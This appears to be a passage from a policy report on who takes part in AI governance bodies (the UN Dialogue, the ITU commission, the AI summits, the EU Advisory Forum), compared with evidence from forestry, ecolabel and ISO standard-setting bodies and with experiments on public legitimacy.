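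Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the meeting. Under the resolution, the co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary of the discussion. They don't need anyone's approval for the text, and the chairs of the EU's code of practice have similar freedom. Unlike the code, which has legal consequences, the summary doesn't require any government or company to act.

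López and Tammsaar reported four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout an AI system's life.
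- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The convergence on human rights that the co-chairs reported is weaker than it appears. Legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! read the participants' statements and found no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so the bloc's members evidently differ. The omissions do not necessarily indicate opposition, since the speeches were short and all these states had accepted a resolution that lists human rights among the Dialogue's topics. Still, the co-chairs had some discretion in describing this as convergence, and rights groups would welcome their choice.

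Those groups had asked for much more. On 31 July five civil society coalitions published their requests for the summary in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the summary to take a precautionary approach as its baseline, call for human rights checks before harm occurs, and name uses that warrant a ban or moratorium, such as biometric mass surveillance and AI that enables lethal force. The summary appeared later, so readers can compare the two, but a match would not show that any state had changed its position.

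The coalitions also complained that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. They asked organisers to tell speakers clearly when they had a slot, and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. Speakers who get late notice can do little to coordinate with a friendly government.

Two other limits matter more than the speaking slots. The United States stayed outside the Dialogue or on its margins, as Aneja and Gupta put it, so the talks largely lacked the government with the most influence over the leading developers. Aneja and Gupta also note that the UN has no authority to turn statements made there into obligations.

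The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, comes closer to a decision. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are supposed to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. They must take other participants' contributions into account, but those participants will not be parties to the agreement. The Council of Europe had a similar arrangement, in which observers could speak in plenary while states negotiated the text. In a later review, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel.

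### A commission with few campaigners

During the same week in Geneva, a dispute broke out over another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, had recently created. More than 35 organisations and 11 individuals signed ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, objecting that campaigners and academics seemed to have no meaningful place among the commission's members or in how it is run. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Association for Progressive Communications and the Center for Democracy & Technology, along with many groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

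They asked for independent civil society and academic participation inside the commission, and for a regular way to feed expertise into its work. They also asked the ITU to explain how the commission relates to the UN's panel and Dialogue. The ITU should answer that last request first, because the missing seats matter much more if governments will rely on the commission's advice. A seat may not be worth a small group's time if the commission is mainly a showcase for the ITU's annual AI summit.

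The signatories based their request mostly on the ITU's record. Since the World Summit on the Information Society more than 20 years ago, the ITU has endorsed the idea that governments and companies should not settle internet policy by themselves. The complaint about consistency and input legitimacy is fair. But the signatories don't identify any advice that other members would have changed, and the commission is too new for anyone to know whether they would have changed any.

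### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Between 2023 and 2026, governments held four large AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Attendance widened over the series. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes limited civil society participation at Bletchley. Paris had a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, but few of them got into the main event. Critics complained especially about how few participants came from poorer countries, according to *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026).

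India went furthest in involving people outside government. It set up expert groups before the February 2026 summit, put civil society sessions on the official programme and opened the summit to the public. But civil society was not allowed in on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the final declaration.

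Hickok and colleagues have mixed views of the New Delhi declaration, which civil society should like best if attendance alone changed texts. They welcome its emphasis on wider access to AI and locally useful innovation, but find it weak on human rights and see no mechanism for checking whether countries keep their voluntary promises. The parts they like may also reflect India's role as host more than who attended, since India had its own reasons to stress the needs of poorer countries. Because the four summits had hosts with different priorities, it is hard to separate the effect of who attended from the effect of who wrote the agenda.

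At the Seoul summit, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments, which included publishing how they would handle severe risks. Their presence had a concrete result because developers can promise to change their own conduct, whereas campaigners such as human rights groups can only ask others to act.

Hickok and her co-authors are not neutral, because they work for two organisations that campaign for more participation and ran a large side event in New Delhi. But their main complaint is about the summits' structure and is easy to verify. The summits have no permanent secretariat and no standard way of collecting outside contributions, and each host starts again. Nobody is responsible for recording what a working group recommended and what the governments did about it, so outsiders would struggle to prove that a recommendation reached the declaration even if it did.

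### The EU's Advisory Forum

The AI Act gives outsiders a more settled position by creating an Advisory Forum to advise the European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Act requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, small and larger firms.

The Forum first met in June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, the members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs to two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics, represents the commercial ones.

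The Forum has 174 people and meets about twice a year, so the co-chairs, who lead it and speak for it elsewhere, may well have more influence than the other members. Uuk reports that two days after the election, leaders of the Forum were at a meeting of the AI Board to discuss how the bodies could work together. Because each side has one co-chair, neither can easily present its own opinion as the Forum's. This arrangement could also produce cautious advice, because a digital rights lawyer and a software executive will both sign a text only if it avoids much of what divides them. Starkdata's interests also differ from those of Google and OpenAI, so the commercial side may need to settle its own disputes first.

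The Commission still has a good deal of control over the agenda. At the November meeting, the AI Office presented possible subjects for advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents in small groups. They also discussed the Forum's future work, so they may be able to add their own subjects.

The Forum has not yet had time to influence anything important. It began work almost a year after the chairs finished the code of practice, when JTC 21's first standard was close to approval. But the Act requires the Commission to consult it when preparing requests for standards, and when drafting the common specifications that could replace a late or inadequate standard. The Forum must also publish an annual report. If that report records what members advised before the Commission acts on AI companions or agents, outsiders will be able to compare the advice with the Commission's actions.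 If it only lists meetings and topics, they will not be able to make that comparison, just as they still cannot for most of the comments on the code of practice.

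## What studies of many bodies find about strict rules and public trust

There are too few AI bodies to compare statistically, and they differ in much more than their members. But forestry, farming, mining and clothing have had multistakeholder bodies since the 1990s, so researchers can compare dozens of them. Many run certification schemes, which let companies that pass an audit put a label on their products.

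On average, schemes run by industry have weaker rules than schemes run by outsiders. It is much less clear that adding outsiders to a body makes its rules stricter, or that stricter rules help the people they are supposed to protect.

### Two forest labels

Environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty in Rio. Its members vote in three chambers, for economic, social and environmental interests, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer countries and members from poorer countries each have half the votes.

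European forest owners set up a rival in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes. Outsiders can also take part in PEFC, so *The New Regulators* (2017), a survey of 45 international initiatives by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, counts it as a multistakeholder body. But PEFC was one of three initiatives whose main decision-making body had at least four industry representatives for every one from any other group, and none of the three had voting rules to correct the imbalance.

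In *Governing through Markets* (2004), the political scientists Cashore, Auld and Newsom compared the FSC with competing industry and landowner schemes in North America and Europe. The FSC's rules covered more subjects, including indigenous rights, and left companies less discretion. The competitors relied more on flexible goals and management procedures. A procedural rule might require a logging company to have a plan for protecting streams, while a stricter one would specify how wide a strip of trees to leave standing beside them.

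The FSC's balanced chambers don't fully explain this. Its founders wanted strict rules from the start, and at first they gave economic interests only a quarter of the votes. Business gained voting power when the FSC adopted three equal chambers in 1996, after the founders had already set its direction.

In 1999, after an activist campaign, Home Depot announced that it would prefer certified wood. Around that time the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, the American timber industry's own certification scheme, added outsiders to its board and strengthened its auditing. Pressure from buyers and competition from the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) probably contributed to both changes, so the outsiders may not have caused the stricter auditing.

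Strict rules also don't guarantee less deforestation. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) compared certified and uncertified forests in Mexico and could not detect any effect of FSC certification on deforestation.

### Sponsors and rules in 189 ecolabels

Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017), in *The institutional design of ecolabels*, made a much larger comparison. They started with 352 labels based in OECD countries. An online directory had complete information on 87 of them. The researchers sent a questionnaire to the managers of the other 265, and 102 replied, which gave them 189 labels in all. Independent organisations sponsored 117 of these, industry associations 41 and governments 31. The managers gave yes-or-no answers about their labels' rules:

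| Rule | Independent | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must supply specific data | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| Sponsor assesses environmental or social impacts | 70% | 71% | 46% |
| Performance must improve over time | 62% | 61% | 44% |
| Third-party audits | 64% | 68% | 49% |
| Third-party certification | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| Corrective action reports required or recommended | 80% | 65% | 68% |
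| Audit or assessment reports made public | 38% | 36% | 24% |

Industry labels were the most likely to ask companies for data but the least likely to assess impacts. Companies can meet a data requirement fairly easily if nobody evaluates the figures afterwards.

The most reliable result is the gap on impact assessment, which is 24 percentage points between independent and industry labels. Darnall and colleagues also report that the gaps on third-party audits and certification are statistically significant at the 5% level. However, a two-sided Fisher test on the published percentages gives p-values of roughly 0.1 for each, so gaps that large would appear about one time in ten even if the sponsor made no difference. Darnall and colleagues may have treated second-party audits as a separate category in their test, which could explain the discrepancy. The gaps on corrective action and public reports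 were not significant.

Industry labels were also harder to survey. Judging from the published shares, the sample included about 60% of the eligible independent labels but only 39% of the industry ones. Darnall and colleagues suspect that industry managers with weak rules were reluctant to answer, which would make the true gap larger. That is plausible, but managers of independent labels with weak rules had a similar reason not to answer. The researchers respond that independent managers tended to provide more information regardless of how strong their rules were.

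A bigger problem for the question of membership is that "independent" bodies need not be multistakeholder. The category includes environmental groups and standards organisations with no industry affiliation, whoever sits on their boards. The study therefore shows that who runs a label matters, but it doesn't test what happens when an industry association gives campaigners a few seats, which is closer to the choice most AI bodies face.

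Agricultural labels complicate the pattern. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods* proposes a way to compare 51 of them by how strict they are and what public benefits they provide. Agricultural labels with broader stakeholder engagement tend to emphasize public benefits more, but industry sponsorship isn't especially common among the lax ones.

### Strict founders and broad boards

The selection problem described in the first section applies here too, and it could produce a large statistical gap by itself.

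Suppose there are 100 schemes, half with strict founders and half with lenient ones. Of the strict founders, 80% invite campaign groups, compared with 20% of the lenient ones. Strict founders end up with strict rules 90% of the time and lenient founders 30% of the time, whether or not they invite campaign groups. Then 39 of the 50 schemes with campaign groups have strict rules (78%), compared with 21 of the 50 without them (42%). This 36-point gap is larger than any in the ecolabel study, even though the campaign groups had no effect on the rules.

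Darnall and colleagues do not try to remove this kind of bias. They base their explanation on sponsors' incentives. Industry associations answer to paying members who would rather not bear the cost of strict rules. Environmental groups may lose donors if their label is weak. Governments want better environmental results but also want to report that many companies have joined.

The bias hardly matters to a shopper, because if industry labels are usually weaker, the sponsor's name is a useful clue whatever the reason. But someone deciding whether to add campaigners to an existing board needs to know whether they would change anything, which a comparison of sponsors can't show. A better study would follow the same schemes as their boards changed, and compare labels for the same kind of product, since fish and furniture may need different rules.

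### Labels without shoppers

Industry sponsors may well write weaker rules for AI too, because the incentives are similar. Any association that depends on its members' fees has a reason to keep its rules affordable for them. This is a reason to be cautious about the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. However, the three companies intend the authority to certify outside auditors, whereas about half of the industry ecolabels had no third-party audits.

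The Frontier Model Forum is a partial exception, since it has only companies as members but requires more of them than the Partnership on AI does. It can be selective because it was set up for a handful of leading developers. An association that wants to label a whole industry's products needs most of the industry as members.

Competition between labels is less likely to carry over to AI. The FSC could put pressure on its rivals because large retailers cared which label their wood had. An AI certificate would need buyers who can tell strict certificates from weak ones and are willing to choose suppliers on that basis. A bank buying software might do this with ISO/IEC 42001. But a job applicant can't choose which screening software an employer uses, and the employer may prefer the cheapest certificate. In those cases, a law such as the AI Act has to create the demand for strict rules that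 shoppers and retailers created for certified wood.

### Forty initiatives and the people they should protect

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is the broadest assessment of whether multistakeholder initiatives protect people. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, examined 40 international initiatives that set standards affecting human rights, including the FSC, PEFC, Fairtrade International and the Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy online. More than 10,000 companies take part in the 40 initiatives.

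Among the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their governing bodies, 98% included both industry and civil society, and 40% included governments. Only 13% included people from the affected populations, such as farm workers or communities near mines, and none gave them a majority.

In the 2017 survey, civil society was the largest group on 18 of 43 governing bodies and industry on 16, while seven had equal numbers of both. Yet MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives "entrench corporate power". It argues that campaign groups need a majority or a consensus to change anything, so companies that like the status quo can block change by withholding their agreement. Campaign groups also have less money and time, and they often disagree among themselves. A company that still loses an argument over abuses can leave the initiative.

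MSI Integrity's overall verdict was that the "grand experiment has failed". It thought the initiatives were useful for learning and building trust, but that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights. Among its findings:

- Nearly a third had no procedure of their own for complaints. Of the 27 that did, only three required input from the people harmed when deciding on a remedy.
- Most did not require any unannounced audits or spot checks.
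- Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives, only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed deadline.
- Of the 20 oldest initiatives, only five had directly measured their effects on the affected people in the previous five years.

MSI Integrity analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and invited all 40 initiatives to check the data, so the evidence about procedures is strong. The evidence about effects is weaker, because an initiative that never measured its effects may still have had some. MSI Integrity reports that outside research, most of it on farming and forestry, has been mixed and inconclusive.

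The review also has no comparison group of industry-only schemes, so it can show that mixed boards fell short of human rights standards, but not whether they did better or worse than companies would have done alone. MSI Integrity prefers public regulation and worker-designed schemes with legally enforceable standards. Those worker-designed schemes differ from the 40 initiatives in both membership and legal force, so their success would not by itself show which difference was responsible.

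The initiatives' replies were mild. The Ethical Trading Initiative, one of the 40, welcomed the review, acknowledged many of the problems and said it wanted to demonstrate its impact better. It also noted that the label "MSI" covers very different organisations. A response published by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic similarly distinguished initiatives that manage risks among suppliers from Fairtrade's efforts to get small farmers into markets, but agreed that most initiatives fell short of good governance.

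ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, disputed the lack of evidence more directly. Its *Response to MSI Integrity report* points to a website with more than 700 studies and says that standards can prevent the worst practices, raise small farmers' profits and conserve tree cover. The number of studies is little guide to what they found, and ISEAL has an interest in defending its members. It may still be right about trees and profits, since MSI Integrity was asking mainly about human rights. On human rights, ISEAL accepted that standards alone can achieve only so much. It also warned that companies are increasingly writing their own standards with less outside involvement. In some industries, such standards may be the realistic alternative to a disappointing multistakeholder body.

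Of these lessons, the one about affected people probably applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on labels. Workers monitored by software and people denied loans by it are rarely members of the bodies described so far, though unions and consumer groups sometimes speak for them. MSI Integrity argues that such groups are poorly equipped to stand in for them. Affected people could, for example, explain why a complaints procedure that looks adequate on paper would be too risky for an employee to use.

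### Who wins at ISO and the IEC

Simcoe's IETF study measured how long members took to agree, but not who got the text they wanted. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied that at ISO, the IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for company accounts. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and industries and conducted over 200 interviews, partly because these private bodies keep few public records.

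In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), Büthe and Mattli report that European interests tended to prevail in product standards and American interests in financial ones. Economic power can't easily explain this difference, because the same two economies were competing in both fields. In *The New Global Rulers*, they argue that the outcome depended on whether a country's own standards bodies could give firms timely information and help them present a common position.

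European countries typically have one national standards body, which belongs to both ISO and CEN. It can tell firms early about a proposed standard and settle their disagreements before the international meeting. The United States has many competing standards organisations, so an American firm may hear about a project late and then find other Americans arguing against it. In accounting, however, the American system was better organised than the European one.

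Early information matters because drafts become harder to change. A firm that hears about a project at the start can help decide what the standard will cover and may supply the first text. If it joins a year later, it has to persuade the committee to undo work its members have already agreed on. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, a chapter of the book, says that ISO and IEC procedures reward "early uncontested involvement".

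These findings apply fairly directly to AI, since SC 42 is an ISO and IEC committee. They also support what insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory, that large companies supply the first draft in JTC 21. A consumer group probably has more influence if it joins a working group at the outset than if it submits a well-argued comment at the public enquiry. The fast-track procedure that CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2025 makes late comments even less useful.

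These findings warrant caution. The research predates the AI committees and concentrates on rivalry between the United States and Europe, while China is now also very active in SC 42. If Büthe and Mattli are right, China's coordinated approach should serve it well there. They also treat countries as the main competitors, which leaves out companies that work through several delegations at once. Their surveys covered firms, so they don't show whether a consumer group with equally early information would have done as well.

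### Equal seats and a standard nobody can certify

ISO tried an unusually balanced membership when it wrote ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility. From 2005 to 2010, each national delegation could send experts from six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed category of researchers, consultants and others. About 450 experts from 99 countries took part. The national bodies still held the final vote, and 66 of the 71 that voted yes or no approved the text. The United States and India were among the five that voted against.

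ISO 26000 covers human rights, labour practices, the environment, consumer issues and more, but it contains only guidance. A company cannot get a certificate for following it, and according to its text, any offer of certification would misrepresent the standard's purpose.

ISO's management decided in 2004, before the balanced working group first met, that the standard would be guidance and not certifiable. Employers' organisations had been wary of a certifiable standard, so industry may well have influenced that decision. The experts in the working group could not have changed it simply by agreeing with each other, so the lack of certification is not evidence that six groups with such different interests could agree only on something harmless.

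The balanced seats could still have affected the content, such as how much the standard says about labour rights. But ISO had also promised the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, that the text would be consistent with the agency's conventions, so union members were not the only reason to take labour rights seriously.

The ISO 26000 case should carry over to AI because ISO also writes AI standards and the case does not depend on shoppers. ISO's AI committee, SC 42, which insiders describe as dominated by large technology companies, produced a standard that companies can be certified against. ISO 26000 came from a far more balanced group but does not allow certification. Whoever sets a group's mandate can decide how much force its standard will have before the members first meet. Without certificates, there is also no reliable list of the companies that follow ISO 26000,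 so its effects are hard to study.

### What makes the public approve

In 2013, Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer published an early experimental test of whether involving civil society makes a body more acceptable to the public. They gave people randomly assigned information about civil society's part in global environmental negotiations. People saw the negotiations as more legitimate when civil society was involved.

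Later studies examined whether people care more about a fair process or a good result, which correspond roughly to input and output legitimacy. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) ran a survey experiment in four countries about international organisations dealing with the economy, security and climate change. They varied how the organisations made decisions and how well they performed. Both affected people's confidence in the organisations, so neither explains it alone. Fewer of the qualities tested mattered for climate organisations than for economic ones, which suggests that findings about one subject may not fully apply to another.

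Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found less encouraging evidence about process. Across a large number of experiments, a fair procedure made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but getting the decision they wanted mattered far more. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous study, because "outcome" means different things in the two. Dellmuth and her co-authors told people how well an organisation performed its task, while Esaiasson's team looked at whether a decision went the person's own way. These can differ because an effective rule can still be unwelcome to the people it restricts.

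For AI bodies, this means giving civil society a seat may improve public opinion but do little to make a company accept a rule that delays its product. Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice fits this. Nearly 1,000 participants had been able to comment on the drafts, but Meta objected to what the final text required.

The effect on the public may also be smaller outside an experiment. Respondents read a short description of who took part, whereas most people have never heard of JTC 21 or the Partnership on AI. Even well-known labels are poorly understood. Darnall and colleagues cite a survey in which 40% of people in the UK did not know exactly what the EU's ecolabel meant. Shoppers tend to distrust labels from business associations and prefer those from governments or environmental groups, but a label at least shows them a name, whereas chatbot users see no list of the organisations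 that helped write the chatbot's safety rules.

Respondents in the experiments learn that civil society groups took part, but usually not whether they changed anything. If participation alone raises approval, a body can gain public trust from members whose advice it ignores. The groups that left the US facial recognition talks were worried about lending their names to a weak code, and these findings suggest that their participation could have increased public trust in it.
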